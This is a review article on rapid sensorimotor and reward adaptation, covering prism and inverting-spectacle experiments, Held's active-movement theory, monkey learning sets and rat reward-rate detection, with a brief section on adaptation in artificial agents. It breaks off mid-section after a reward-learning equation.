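# Rapid adaptation to altered senses, movements and rewards: findings from neuroscience and their use in artificial agents

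## How adaptation is produced and measured

Sensorimotor adaptation is the recovery of accurate behaviour after a change in the link between what a person or animal does and what it then senses. The standard demonstration uses glasses with prism lenses, which bend light sideways. A wearer who reaches for a cup misses it, misses by less on the next try, and after a few dozen reaches picks it up normally. When the glasses come off, the wearer misses to the opposite side. Hermann von Helmholtz described the effect in the 1860s, and researchers have since used it and similar effects to study how a nervous system stays accurate while muscles tire and tools change. Other experimenters change the reward for an action and measure how quickly an animal changes its choices. More recently, engineers have tried to give robots and learning programs the ability to adapt in these ways.

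### Contingencies and how experimenters change them

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, used the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the rules that govern how sensations change with movement, such as the scene shifting right when you turn your head left. They compare the brain to engineers operating a remote-controlled underwater vessel whose control cable has been scrambled. The engineers have to press levers one at a time and watch the dials to learn what each lever does. On this account, the brain has to learn in a similar way because nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from an eye or a fingertip. O'Regan and Noë wanted to explain visual consciousness, but adaptation research can use a much narrower idea. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, defines a contingency as a quantifiable regularity between an action and its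 sensory consequences. For example, a person learns how soft a sponge is by squeezing it, and an infant with a ribbon tied from one limb to a mobile learns how much movement makes the mobile swing.

A perturbation is a change that an experimenter makes to a rule linking an action to what comes next. The term can also apply to rewards, because a lever that delivers food follows such a rule.

Some perturbations alter the senses, as do prisms and the goggles with which George Stratton turned his own view upside down in the 1890s. Others alter the movement or the feedback from it. In a visuomotor rotation, a screen hides the hand and a cursor represents it, but the cursor moves at a fixed angle to the hand's actual path. In a force field, the person holds the handle of a robot arm that pushes the hand off course, usually harder the faster the hand moves. A third group changes only the rewards,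 so that the lever that used to produce a reward stops doing so and the one next to it starts. The groups overlap in practice, since a person whose rotated cursor misses the target usually loses points as well.

### One session with prisms

A prism experiment normally has at least three phases: a baseline, a period of exposure with the prisms on, and a test after their removal (Petitet, O'Reilly and O'Shea, 2018, *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation*). The table shows invented data for one person whose prisms shift the view 20° to the right. Positive errors are to the right of the target.

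| Phase | Sight of the hand | Reach number | Pointing error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline, no prisms | End of reach only | 1, 2, 3 | +0.4°, −0.6°, +0.1° |
| Exposure, prisms on | End of reach only | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | +8.4°, +5.1°, +3.0°, +1.9°, +1.0° |
| Exposure, continued | End of reach only | 10, 30, 90 | +0.5°, −0.2°, +0.1° |
| Prisms off | None | 1, 2, 3 | −6.1°, −6.6°, −6.3° |
| Prisms off, continued | End of reach only | 1, 2, 3, 10 | −5.2°, −3.3°, −1.8°, −0.1° |

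The numbers are made up, but they follow the averages measured in 13 students with 20° prisms (Magnani, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2022, *Right-deviating prismatic adaptation reduces obsessions in a community sample*). The students erred by 5.5° over their first three exposure trials and by almost nothing over the last three of 90. With the prisms off and the arm covered, they pointed 6.4° to the left.

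The first error is well under 20°, probably in part because a person who can see the end of the reach has time to adjust the movement. The errors then shrink along a learning curve that is steep at first and later flat. Early in this curve, each error is about 40% smaller than the one before, so the learning rate, the fraction of an error that a person corrects on the next trial, is roughly 0.4.

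After the prisms are removed, reaching errors reverse direction, which is called the aftereffect. It holds steady while the hand is hidden, because the person gets no evidence of missing, and disappears within about ten reaches once the hand is visible again. Experimenters therefore keep the hand hidden when measuring the aftereffect, so that the test doesn't erase it.

Two further tests help to locate the change. A blindfolded person points straight ahead of the nose, which measures the felt position of the arm. Then, with eyes open, the person says when a moving light seems to be straight ahead. According to Petitet and colleagues, several studies have found that the shifts on these two tests, taken immediately after exposure, add up to the whole aftereffect in pointing. The aftereffect also depends on what the person saw during exposure. *Visual Feedback Modulates Aftereffects and Electrophysiological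 Markers of Prism Adaptation* (Aziz, MacLean and colleagues, 2020) found an aftereffect of 5.3° when people wearing 17.7° prisms had seen their own hand and the target at the end of each reach, but only 1.9° when a line on a screen had represented the hand. The second group also adapted less completely while wearing the prisms.

### Why the aftereffect matters

Errors that have levelled off by the end of exposure are compatible with two very different kinds of learning. Petitet and colleagues explain the difference with a rifle whose telescopic sight is misaligned, so that every shot lands 10° to the right. The shooter can hit the target either by aiming 10° to the left or by realigning the sight.

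A shooter who has been re-aiming to compensate for a bad sight stops when told that the rifle now has a good one. Likewise, a person who knows that the prism glasses are off has no reason to aim left of the target. If the hand still goes left, the mapping from intended movement to actual movement has changed.

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, rotated a cursor by 70° for 20 trials, told people about the rotation and asked them to use a strategy to counter it. People learned to hit the target, but showed almost no aftereffect when they were then told to move directly to it. Ordinary rotation experiments produce a mixture of deliberate strategy and implicit adaptation. People can compensate fully for a 45° rotation, yet the aftereffect is typically 15° to 25°, according to Tsay, Kim and colleagues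 (2024) in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*. People can drop the rest of the correction when asked.

An aftereffect rules out a correction that the person knows about and can switch off, but it does not by itself prove that the recalibration was automatic. Wang and colleagues introduced the rotation half a degree at a time and delayed the feedback by 1.5 seconds, a delay that earlier work had found to nearly abolish automatic recalibration of movement. People still pointed 10° to 14° off when asked to go straight to the target. The proposed explanation is that they had mistaken part of the rotation for a drift in their own arm and kept allowing for it. Consistent with this, warning people about the rotation beforehand reduced the remaining deviation, and telling them to expect a bias in their own movements increased it.

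### What remains after the errors have gone

Savings is faster learning when a perturbation returns after its effects have washed out. The person in the table would show savings if they put the prisms back on after the last aftereffect had faded and their second learning curve was steeper than the first. This would mean that something from the first episode had survived even though performance looked completely normal. Savings need not apply to everything the person learned. Avraham and Ivry (2025), in *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, isolated the automatic part of rotation learning and found it weaker the second time. The weakening disappeared when they withheld feedback during the washout, so the opposite errors that people normally make in that phase seem to cause it.

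In spontaneous recovery, an adaptation that a person seems to have unlearned comes back without any new errors to drive it. To observe this, experimenters prevent errors with an error clamp, which holds the error at a set value whatever the person does. With a robot arm, the clamp can be a channel with stiff invisible walls that keep the hand moving straight. The person's sideways force against the wall shows what push they expected from the robot. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, trained 14 people in one force field and then briefly in its opposite, until the first adaptation appeared to be gone. In the channel, the forces suited to the first field grew back over 10 to 20 reaches and then slowly faded. Smith and colleagues explained this by two learning processes running side by side,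 one correcting about a fifth of each error and the other about a fiftieth.

Generalisation is the spread of an adaptation to movements or situations that the person did not practise. Prism studies often test it by design, because people practise fast reaches to targets at the side and are then tested on slow, careful reaches to the middle. Petitet and colleagues note that prism aftereffects carry over at least partially to new locations, whereas the effects of a visuomotor rotation drop off sharply with distance from the trained target.

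### Three errors from one reach

Missing a target can lead to different kinds of learning, depending on which expectation the miss violated. One such expectation comes from a forward model, a learned predictor of the sensory result of a motor command. On this theory, when the brain sends a command to the arm, it also predicts the signals that will come back from the eyes and joints.

Suppose a person reaches for a target straight ahead while the cursor's path is rotated 30° to the right of the hand's. The person has noticed the rotation but underestimates it, and deliberately aims 20° to the left. The hand goes where the person aimed, so the cursor lands 10° to the right of the target.

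- The target error, the gap between goal and outcome, is 10°.
- The sensory prediction error is the gap between the sensation expected from the movement and the one received. The forward model predicted a cursor 20° to the left and the cursor turned up 10° to the right, so this error is 30°.
- A hit would have earned one point, and the person thought a hit 60% likely. The expected reward was 0.6, the actual reward was 0, and the reward prediction error is −0.6.

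If the person had aimed 30° to the left, the target error would have been zero and the reward better than expected, but the sensory prediction error would still have been 30°. Papers do not always use these terms so strictly. *The effect of reward on motor learning* applies "reward prediction error" to any feedback that only reports success or failure, presuming that people always expect to succeed.

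Izawa and Shadmehr (2011), in *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation*, tested whether the two kinds of error produce different kinds of learning. One group saw a cursor that the experimenters gradually rotated by up to 8°. A second group had no cursor and learned only whether each reach had hit, while the rewarded direction shifted on the same schedule. Both groups changed their reaches by about 7.5°. Afterwards, participants pointed with the left hand to where they thought the right hand had just been. Those who had seen the cursor misjudged the place by 8.8° more than before training, while those who had learned from reward alone showed no reliable change. Izawa and Shadmehr concluded that only sensory prediction errors alter the forward model. A third group, which saw the cursor briefly at the end of each reach, fell between the other two, which makes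 the conclusion more convincing.

Learning from reward also generalised less to neighbouring targets than learning from the cursor did. In the review by Tsay and colleagues, deliberate strategies generalise broadly and automatic learning narrowly. The reward result conflicts with this pattern only if the people learning from reward were using a strategy, and with a slow shift of 8° they may not have been.

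### How fast is rapid?

Rapid adaptation covers at least three ranges of time, the shortest of which falls within a single movement. After practice in a force field, the arm's corrective response to a sudden push already reflects the learned forces about 60 milliseconds after the push, according to *Adaptive Feedback Control in Human Reaching Adaptation to Force Fields*. This response draws quickly on earlier learning. Crevecoeur, Mathew and colleagues (2020) looked for fast learning itself in *Feedback Adaptation to Unpredictable Force Fields in 250 ms*. They applied sideways forces on one reach in six, in a random direction, so that participants could not prepare. The initial deflection of the hand did not reliably shrink with experience, but the overshoot on the way back did, and muscle activity began to differ between early and late disturbed reaches about 250 milliseconds into the movement.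 Because this result compares early and late trials, it shows when an improved correction appears within a reach. The researchers' forces were unpredictable, so it is reasonable to infer further that the nervous system adapts afresh within each reach, but the comparison does not show this directly.

Most of the classic results show adaptation over tens of trials, which takes minutes. In the main experiment by Aziz and colleagues, errors with prisms levelled off after about 30 reaches.

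With longer practice, the learning curve no longer indicates how durable the adaptation is. Petitet and colleagues describe a prism study by Inoue and colleagues in which the aftereffect decayed quickly after 30 exposure trials but was very stable after 500, even though pointing had been accurate for most of those 500 trials. How long the memory lasts also depends on what kind of memory it is. Wang and colleagues cite rotation studies in which half of the unconscious learning was gone after a one-minute break. They also cite others in which people were told to ignore the feedback, and the unconscious learning barely decayed over many days.

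### Terms for artificial agents

An artificial agent acts through a policy, the function that turns its observations into actions. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many attempts, often to increase the total reward. Training is followed by deployment, the period of use, a division that animals do not have. Designers commonly freeze the weights at deployment, although some systems go on learning.

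Frozen weights restrict how an agent can adapt. Suppose someone has knocked a robot arm's camera 10° sideways. A policy that takes one picture of the target and issues the whole movement at once will miss by 10° on every reach, because the same picture passed through the same weights gives the same command. A policy that receives many pictures per second, showing the gripper as well as the target, can close the gap between them during the reach, but its next reach will start with the same error.

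To improve its next reach, the agent has to retain information from earlier ones. Some networks keep internal activity from one moment to the next, and designers can also give a policy a record of its recent observations and actions. On the tenth reach, the agent can then use its nine earlier misses, provided that training has already shaped the weights to use such a history. Erasing the memory removes the correction immediately. If the memory remains when someone straightens the camera, the robot's next reach can miss in the opposite direction, which is called an aftereffect.

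## Displaced and inverted vision (1860s to 1999)

Much of the early evidence on adaptation comes from people who wore spectacles that displaced or inverted their vision and wrote down what happened. Nearly everyone agreed that the wearers adapted, but they disagreed about whether the change was in where the wearers felt their arms to be, which way their eyes seemed to point, or how the world looked.

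### Helmholtz and the other hand

The idea of reaching for things while looking through a prism probably slightly predates Helmholtz's use of it. The physiologist Johann Czermak recommended it to teachers, apparently in the 1850s, in *Zu Volkmann's Lehre von der „Richtung der Gesichtsobjecte“*. He had in mind a patient who had learned to see with a squinting eye and, after a surgeon straightened it, looked for everything too far to the right. A prism would cause the same error in anyone. Czermak described the peculiar confusion that follows when sight and touch disagree, but not how people overcome it.

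In 1867, Helmholtz described how he adapted to prism spectacles. *Oculomotor adaptation to wedge prisms with no part of the body seen* (McLaughlin, Rifkin and Webster, 1966) quotes his procedure in translation. He put on the spectacles, looked at an object, shut his eyes, reached for it and missed to one side. He could correct the error by reaching for things repeatedly with his eyes shut or, faster, by touching them a few times while he watched his hand through the prisms. When he then reached again with his eyes shut, his hand went to the object.

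Helmholtz also wanted to know what had changed to correct his reaching. He practised with only his right hand, keeping the left out of sight, and afterwards the left hand also reached correctly. A change in how his right arm felt could not have helped the left, so he concluded that the change was in his judgement of where his eyes were pointing, which guides both hands.

The transfer between hands doesn't prove this. Helmholtz apparently tested himself with the prisms still on, and he knew what they did, so he may have corrected his aim deliberately. Someone who deliberately reaches a bit to the left can do so with either hand.

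### Stratton's eight days

George Stratton, a psychologist at the University of California, used his inverting lenses to test a theory of upright vision. The lens of the eye casts an upside-down image on the retina, and some theorists thought that people see the world upright because of this inversion. They believed the mind projects each sensation back along the line of the incoming light, and those lines cross inside the eye. If they were right, a person whose retinal image was turned upright by lenses should keep seeing the world upside down.

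Stratton published a preliminary trial in 1896 and a longer one in 1897. He looked with one eye through a short tube of lenses that rotated the image by 180°, which swapped left and right as well as top and bottom. The field of view was small, and he wore a blindfold at night. *The world is upside down* (Sachse, Beermann and colleagues, 2017), a history of goggle research, puts his total time wearing the lenses at 87 hours. His diary runs to an eighth day, so he wore them for about 11 hours a day.

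*Vision Without Inversion of the Retinal Image* reports that by the seventh day Stratton's hands seldom set off in the wrong direction, but they went the wrong distance. When a friend held out a hand in the lower part of his view, he reached too high, because that part of the view had always meant something farther up. He had more trouble with left and right than with up and down, and on the eighth day he still often began a movement with the wrong hand. His explanation was that a hand and a foot are easy to tell apart by sight, but a person's two hands look so alike that confusing them contradicts little of what the person sees.

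His old sense of position lasted longest for the parts of his body that he could never see. Once he sat with his head bowed towards an open fire and closed his eyes. At first he pictured the fire where he had just seen it. Then the top of his head grew warm, and he pictured the fire where it would have been before the experiment, because he had never seen his scalp in a new position.

He saw the world upright some of the time, depending on how he felt his body was positioned. While he had its new position vividly in mind, he wrote, "everything was right side up". When the old sense of his body came back, the scene still looked normal, but he seemed to be viewing it from an inverted body.

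Stratton argued that a person's whole visual scene can be upright or inverted only in relation to what the person feels and does. On his account, long experience ties each felt place to a seen place, so that touching a table suggests where the table will appear. The lenses broke these links, and new ones formed with practice. Vision is upright when sight and touch agree. Nothing had rotated as he adapted, because his touch sensations had stayed where they were and "simply got a new visual translation".

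When an assistant took out Stratton's lenses, the room looked bewildering to him for several hours, though hardly upside down. He walked into chairs he was trying to avoid and raised his leg for the stairs almost a foot too early. The aftereffect was strong in his movements but at most doubtful in the orientation of what he saw.

### The Innsbruck goggles

Theodor Erismann and his student Ivo Kohler made the University of Innsbruck the centre of this research from the 1930s. Their best-known device, from 1947, was a mirror worn in front of the eyes that reversed top and bottom but not left and right. People wore such goggles for days or weeks during ordinary life, including on circus visits and ski tours. According to Sachse and colleagues, Kohler wore a pair of reversing spectacles day and night for 124 days.

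Sachse and colleagues describe three typical phases. For the first three days the world looked upside down, and wearers held a cup the wrong way up for someone to fill, or took a high step to clear a ceiling lamp. By the fifth day, things that had looked inverted suddenly looked upright when the wearer traced them by hand. From the sixth day on, vision was permanently upright and behaviour was faultless. When the wearers took the goggles off, the world looked upside down again for a few minutes.

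The psychologist Kottenhoff's 1961 review of the Innsbruck work describes a less clear-cut change than this account and the similar popular one, in which the brain takes about a week to flip the picture back. From about the third day, the five people who wore the mirror between 1947 and 1954 found the view ambiguous. An object might look inverted one moment and normal the next, depending on its surroundings and on how badly it seemed to defy gravity. Kottenhoff thought that they were using what they knew to interpret an inverted image, and had not fully regained upright vision.

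Other long-term wearers also disagreed. Of five classical studies with inverting spectacles, only Stratton's and a 1952 study by Snyder and Pronko led to reports of some form of upright vision. In a series of Japanese experiments of similar length, people's awareness that their view was transposed remained stronger than their conviction that the new view was real. None of the classical investigators had supported a claim of upright vision with a test that the wearer's knowledge of the scene couldn't influence.

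### A check with a scanner

David Linden and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research in Frankfurt reported such tests in 1999. Four men, three of them members of the research team, wore inverting spectacles for six to ten days. One wore prisms that rotated the view by 180°, like Stratton's lenses, but for both eyes instead of one. The other three wore a mirror of the Innsbruck type.

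Their movements recovered much as in the older reports. On the third day they walked freely without a stick, and in the second half of the experiment they found their way through a crowded department store and rode bicycles. Fine work was still slow on the last day, when copying an object in toy bricks took twice as long as it had before the experiment.

No one reported that upright vision had returned. At times the men felt that they, rather than the world, were upside down, which is close to what Stratton wrote. But their reports are weak evidence because three of the four had helped to design the study, so the other measurements matter more.

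One test used shading. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top looks like a bump and one that is bright at the bottom looks like a hollow. Inverting spectacles swap the two. If the brain had turned the image back before it worked out the shapes, bumps should have looked like bumps again. For three of the men, they never did. The fourth began to waver on day five, and from then on about 75% of his answers fitted the normal orientation. He never said that the world looked upright, but his results deserve some weight because they resemble the ambiguity that Kottenhoff described, and with only four people it is hard to call him an exception.

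In a second test, the men got steadily faster at reading normally printed phrases through the spectacles, but throughout the experiment they read faster when the researchers turned the print upside down, so that its image fell on the retina in the usual orientation.

The researchers also examined the map of the visual field in the early visual areas at the back of the brain, where neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the retina. They showed participants a rotating wedge in the scanner and checked whether each point on the cortex still preferred the same direction as before. Between 64.5% and 86% of points did, and the researchers attributed the rest to variation between measurements. A true reversal would have brought the figure close to zero. The lowest figure came from the man with the ambiguous shading judgements, but he was scanned on day four, before his answers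 changed.

Together these results contradict most of the popular story, at least for the first ten days. The brain did not turn the image over at any stage before it extracted shape from shading, yet the men still learned to ride a bicycle. The tests can't exclude a later and looser change, in which the world comes to seem normal although the brain still interprets shading and print by their orientation on the retina. A lifetime of reading letters in one retinal orientation could keep inverted print slow to read whatever else had changed. Stratton claimed a change of this looser kind, and the results count less against his claim than against the version that popular accounts attribute to him.

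The men also had almost no aftereffect. They were dizzy for about half an hour after taking off the spectacles but otherwise readjusted easily. That would make sense if they had mostly learned a skill they could put aside with the spectacles. The near absence of an aftereffect doesn't fit well with Stratton's collisions with chairs, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

Animal studies also give little support to the idea of a flipped map. Sugita recorded from 119 cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys that had worn left-right reversing prisms for six weeks. Such cells normally respond only to the opposite side of the view, but 43 of the 119 responded to both sides. Sachse and colleagues count this as plasticity in response to reversed input, while Linden's group read it as deterioration because the cells showed no preference for the orientation of a line or the direction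 of its motion. Cats whose eyes had been surgically rotated did not learn to compensate and almost stopped using vision within days. Young barn owls that grow up wearing prisms do far better, though they mainly adjust their hearing.

### Held's claim about self-produced movement

Stratton had noticed that his world was most harmonious while he was walking about or rocking in his chair, and that old impressions returned when he sat still. In the late 1950s the American psychologist Richard Held developed this kind of observation into a theory. He proposed that the nervous system stores each motor command together with the sensation that the resulting movement produces, which is called reafference. Prisms make the stored pairs wrong, and as a person moves, newer pairs gradually outweigh the old ones. The theory is an early relative of the forward model. It predicts that you should not adapt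 if somebody else moves your arm, because you get the sensation without having issued a command, so there is no pair to store.

Held and Alan Hein tested this in 1958. People marked where the corners of a square seemed to be, before and after watching one of their hands through a prism. While watching, some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who had moved the hand themselves compensated for the prism.

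Held found the same with the whole body. People who walked about wearing prisms corrected their sense of visual direction, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. Held and Mikaelian then let people drive the wheelchair themselves. These people controlled their own movement and saw the results, but they didn't adapt either. Held proposed that the feedback has to come from the behaviour that is to adapt, in this case walking. That may be right, but it narrows the claim considerably, because other kinds of self-produced movement would then not be enough.

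Held became famous for an experiment without prisms, in which he and Hein reared ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit carousel. One kitten of each pair walked, which turned the carousel. The other rode in a basket on the far side and saw much the same things, but couldn't walk. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while those that had ridden showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

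In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding in a basket had made the passive kittens generally timid or slow. They let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten did well on the cliff with the first eye open but failed with the second. General timidity can't explain this difference, since both results came from the same animal.

These kittens, however, were acquiring visual control for the first time, not adjusting to a change in a contingency they already knew. The result is evidence about adaptation only if initial learning and adaptation depend on the same process, as Held thought they did.

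### Adaptation without moving

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the human results. At least seven studies between 1964 and 1979 found no significant difference between active and passive movement. The best documented is *The role of movement in perceptual adaptation to a tilted retinal image* (1967), in which Mack tried to repeat an experiment by Mikaelian and Held with prisms that tilt the view.

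Mack had a theoretical reason to expect a different outcome. Suppose the prisms make a vertical door frame look tilted, and you sit down while looking at it. Its image stays in place on the retina as you sink, whereas the image of a frame that was really tilted would slide sideways, so you can tell that the tilt is not real. Being lowered in a lift gives you the same information, provided you know which way you are moving.

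Sixteen students wore prisms that made a corridor look tilted by 40°. In one session they walked inside a small cart, pushing it along, and in another they stood on the cart while Mack pushed it. In both sessions they held a bite bar, so that they could not move their own heads while riding. After half an hour they took off the prisms and set a glowing rod to vertical in the dark. The aftereffect was 3.6° when they had walked and 3.7° when they had ridden. Students who adapted well in one session tended to adapt well in the other.

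Ten of the students also sat still in the corridor for half an hour, and their aftereffect was smaller, at 1.1°. Mack took the difference as proof that movement, whether active or passive, provides useful information. This result is less certain because the stationary session always came last, and Mack mentions that aftereffects were nearly always largest in a person's first session. Order may therefore explain some of the drop. The comparison of active and passive movement does not have this problem, because half of the students began with each.

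Mack also could not explain why Mikaelian and Held had obtained a different result. They had used half as much tilt as Mack but found an aftereffect of 6.8° in people who walked, nearly twice Mack's figure. Their exposure lasted an hour, but other work in Mack's laboratory suggested that the second half-hour does not increase the aftereffect.

If the command to move is not what matters, the nervous system must detect errors in its calibration some other way. Hans Wallach and others suggested that it uses the mismatch between where a limb looks to be and where it feels to be, which is present whether the limb moves by itself, is pushed or lies still. *Adaptation to Displaced Vision* (Lackner, 1974) extended the idea to targets. Twenty-four people wore prisms and could not see their hands. They showed an aftereffect only when they saw a target in a different direction from where they felt it.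 Held's theory does not obviously explain why this disagreement would matter.

In 1988, Walk and colleagues challenged the kitten findings, suspecting that animals in a basket pay less attention. To hold the interest of kittens that could not walk, they showed them toy cars racing round a track or let them set their go-cart moving by lifting their heads. These kittens could tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them could not. Inattention might also explain the results from the kittens with one good eye, if they had paid less attention to everything they saw while riding. But the go-cart kittens controlled their own motion, so their results are stronger evidence against a need for walking than against a need for control.

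### One hand or both

In 1963 Charles Harris reported a result that contradicted Helmholtz. People repeatedly pointed at a target while watching the pointing hand through a prism. They adapted, but the correction did not transfer to the other hand.

Harris inferred that the arm had come to feel as if it were where the prism made it appear. If the prism shifts the view to the right, then after practice a hand that is straight ahead feels as though it were off to the right. To put the hand where a target appears, the person now holds it farther to the left than before, which is correct when looking through the prism. The other arm has not changed. The account also predicts an error when vision plays no part, and the blindfolded straight-ahead test detects this error.

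Harris's account reverses Stratton's. Stratton had insisted that his sensations of touch never moved and that only the visual sensations paired with them changed. Harris argued that vision stayed fixed and the felt position of the body changed. Stratton's diary gives some support to both views. While he watched a moving limb, he felt it where he saw it, but when he looked away, he usually felt it in its old place again.

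Head movement seemed for a while to explain why Helmholtz and Harris got different results. Helmholtz had been free to move his head, while Harris's participants had not, and in 1964 Hamilton found that adaptation transferred to the other hand only when the head was free. McLaughlin and Bower could not confirm this. But the idea that the conditions of practice determine what changes proved useful, and McLaughlin and colleagues later measured both kinds of change in the same people.

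Twelve students looked through 11° prisms at a glowing line and set a pointer beneath it without seeing their hand. Between settings they had five-second exposures totalling 75 seconds. In one condition the room was dark except for the line. In two others a panel and the pointer were lit, and the students only looked. In the last they saw their own hand move the pointer. The researchers took the shift in where a student placed "straight ahead" in the dark as the change in felt hand position, and attributed the rest of the improvement to a change in the judged direction of gaze.

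In the last condition, the two changes added up. At first the line seemed to be 7.6 cm to the right of its true position. By the end, the students' sense of where they were looking had shifted by 5.4 cm, so the line seemed only 2.2 cm to the right. Their unseen hand was by then 1.5 cm to the left of where they felt it to be, so when they aimed at where the line seemed to be, they set the pointer only 0.7 cm to the right of its true position.

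Students who saw only the lit panel, and no part of their body, still shifted their judged gaze by 5.0 cm. Their felt hand position moved slightly the wrong way. McLaughlin and colleagues suggested that the prisms had made the flat panel look turned, with one edge nearer than the other, and that people tend to judge straight ahead as the direction at right angles to a surface in front of them. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for puzzling 1923 experiments in which Margaret Wooster's participants adapted to prisms without seeing themselves.

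The students made all of these settings with the prisms on, so the method could count deliberate correction as a change in judged gaze. A student who noticed the error and allowed for it would point more accurately at the line without any change in "straight ahead". Recovering 90% of the displacement in 75 seconds is remarkably fast, and some of that recovery may have been deliberate. McLaughlin and colleagues knew that aftereffects are usually smaller than adaptation measured through the prisms, and they cite a practised wearer who adapted completely but had no aftereffect. They preferred their own measure because it tracks the recovery as it happens.

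They also suggested a way to reconcile the conflicting findings on active movement. Researchers who found it essential may have been measuring changes in felt limb position, while those who found it unnecessary may have been measuring changes in judged direction of gaze. This is plausible for reaching, but it does not explain the conflict over tilted vision, where Mack and the pair whose work she repeated used the same kind of judgement, which involved no pointing, and still disagreed.

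### Where the argument stood by 1999

Helmholtz and Harris were both partly right. Felt limb position and judged gaze can each change, and how much each changes depends on what a person sees and does during practice. Harris's part of the answer remained influential for longer, since later accounts of automatic recalibration again give a central role to the felt position of the hand.

By the late 1970s, most researchers had settled on a weaker claim than Held's, that moving yourself helps adaptation but is not required. Irvin Rock, in whose group Mack had worked, thought that movement matters only for the information it provides. Held had left the subject by then. There are too many failed replications to dismiss, but they do not show that active and passive movement are always equally effective, since many of the studies were small and "passive" covered anything from having the head clamped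 to being pushed around in a wheelchair. People who adapt without moving at all are hard to reconcile with Held's theory, in which adaptation requires motor commands.

Moving is not sufficient for adaptation either. The results from people who drove their own wheelchairs already suggested this, and patients with damage to the cerebellum are stronger evidence, because many of them reach actively and see every miss but still hardly adapt to prisms.

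## Adjusting to changed rewards (1949 to 2026)

Someone wearing prisms who misses a cup can see how far off the reach was, and on which side. An animal whose usual lever stops delivering food gets much less information. It can't learn from the failure what to do instead, and if the lever sometimes failed before, one more failure may not indicate that anything has changed. Animals still often adapt to changed rewards within minutes, and well-trained monkeys can pick the right one of two new objects after a single mistake.

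### Learning sets and reversals

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that became better at learning. A monkey saw two objects, one with food under it, and could move one of them. After a few trials with the same pair, Harlow started a new problem with a different pair. The monkey's first choice in each problem was a guess, so its second choice showed how much it had learned from one outcome. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that the monkeys got 52% of these second choices right on the first eight problems, barely better than chance. On the last 112 of the 344 problems, they got more than 90% right.

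Harlow called the improvement a learning set, which he defined as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters" (quoted in Thomas, 2012, *Learning set formation and conceptualization*). According to one later theory, this kind of training turns the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, into a fast learning system in its own right.

The simplest explanation is that the monkeys had learned a rule to choose an object again if it had just had food under it, and otherwise switch to the other one. This fits poorly with a finding in Medin's review that well-trained monkeys usually did better after a wrong first choice than after a right one, although the two outcomes are equally informative. Harlow attributed some of the errors to curiosity, because a monkey that had found food under one object sometimes went to look under the other. Medin doubted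 that the monkeys needed an abstract rule. He proposed that a monkey remembers which object it expects to find food under, and learns over many problems to act on that expectation whatever the object looks like.

Practice alone is not enough to form a learning set. In one study, monkeys given 2,000 trials on six fixed pairs of objects did no better on new problems than monkeys without this training. In another, five monkeys practised with only four objects, but in every possible pairing and with each object in a pair sometimes the correct one. They solved new problems well straight away. So did chimpanzees after practising repeatedly on a single pair in which the correct object kept changing. Having to switch choices often therefore seems to help, though a variety of objects also helps.

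Monkeys can remember many solved problems for months, although Harlow doubted that his own monkeys remembered the hundreds they had solved. In later work, four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs still chose correctly about 90% of the time after one to seven months. An animal can therefore learn new contingencies quickly without discarding the old ones.

In reversal learning, the experimenter keeps the same two objects but swaps their rewards, so the animal has to overcome a preference that used to be right. When monkeys in one study first met reversed problems mixed in with new ones, they chose wrongly on 80% of first trials, as expected, since they had not yet seen the new rewards. With practice, this fell to 60%. In a later repetition, one monkey did better than chance on these first trials. It had presumably learned that a familiar pair came back with its rewards swapped, which is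 closer to recognising a situation than to relearning it.

### Rats that followed the odds

Harlow's problems had a definite answer, but many sources of food provide it only some of the time. In *The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward*, Gallistel and colleagues (2001) studied how quickly rats notice when such odds change. A rat holding down either of two levers sometimes received a pulse of pleasurable brain stimulation. A timer on each lever made the next reward available after a random interval, and the reward stayed available until the rat collected it. On such schedules, animals tend to divide their time between the options in proportion to the rewards they collect from each.

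In the crucial phase, the ratio between the two reward rates could be 9:1, 3:1, 1:1, 1:3 or 1:9. It changed without warning somewhere in the middle of each two-hour session, while the total stayed at about 9.4 rewards a minute. Gallistel's *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* describes more than 100 of these transitions. A rat often went from one stable division of its time to a very different one in fewer than five rounds of visits to the two levers, and sometimes in what looked like a single round.

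To explain this abruptness, Gallistel proposes that the rat has a fixed policy of dividing its time according to the income it estimates from each lever, and that only the estimates change. If the rat notices that the rates have changed, it can discard its older observations and jump to a new estimate. Gallistel thinks the abruptness rules out a popular explanation, in which the animal compares what it earns per minute spent at each lever and shifts a little towards the better one. Such an animal would have to pass through intermediate divisions of its time and stay at each long enough to judge the results.

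The rats also shifted about as early as they could have. Gallistel and colleagues ran a statistical change detector on the same sequence of rewards, and when the rat changed its behaviour, the detector usually still gave a low probability that the rates had changed. But a rat that reacts to such weak evidence should also sometimes react when the rates have not changed. An analysis that looks for one change per session would tend to miss these false alarms.

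How quickly the rats adjusted depended on what they were used to. After many sessions with constant reward rates, they adjusted slowly when the rates changed. They became nearly ideal detectors of changes only when Gallistel and colleagues changed the rates between and within every session.

### How much to learn from one outcome

The standard mathematical description of reward learning is simpler than Gallistel's. The learner keeps an estimate V of what an option is worth and corrects it after each outcome r:

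V ← V + α(r − V)

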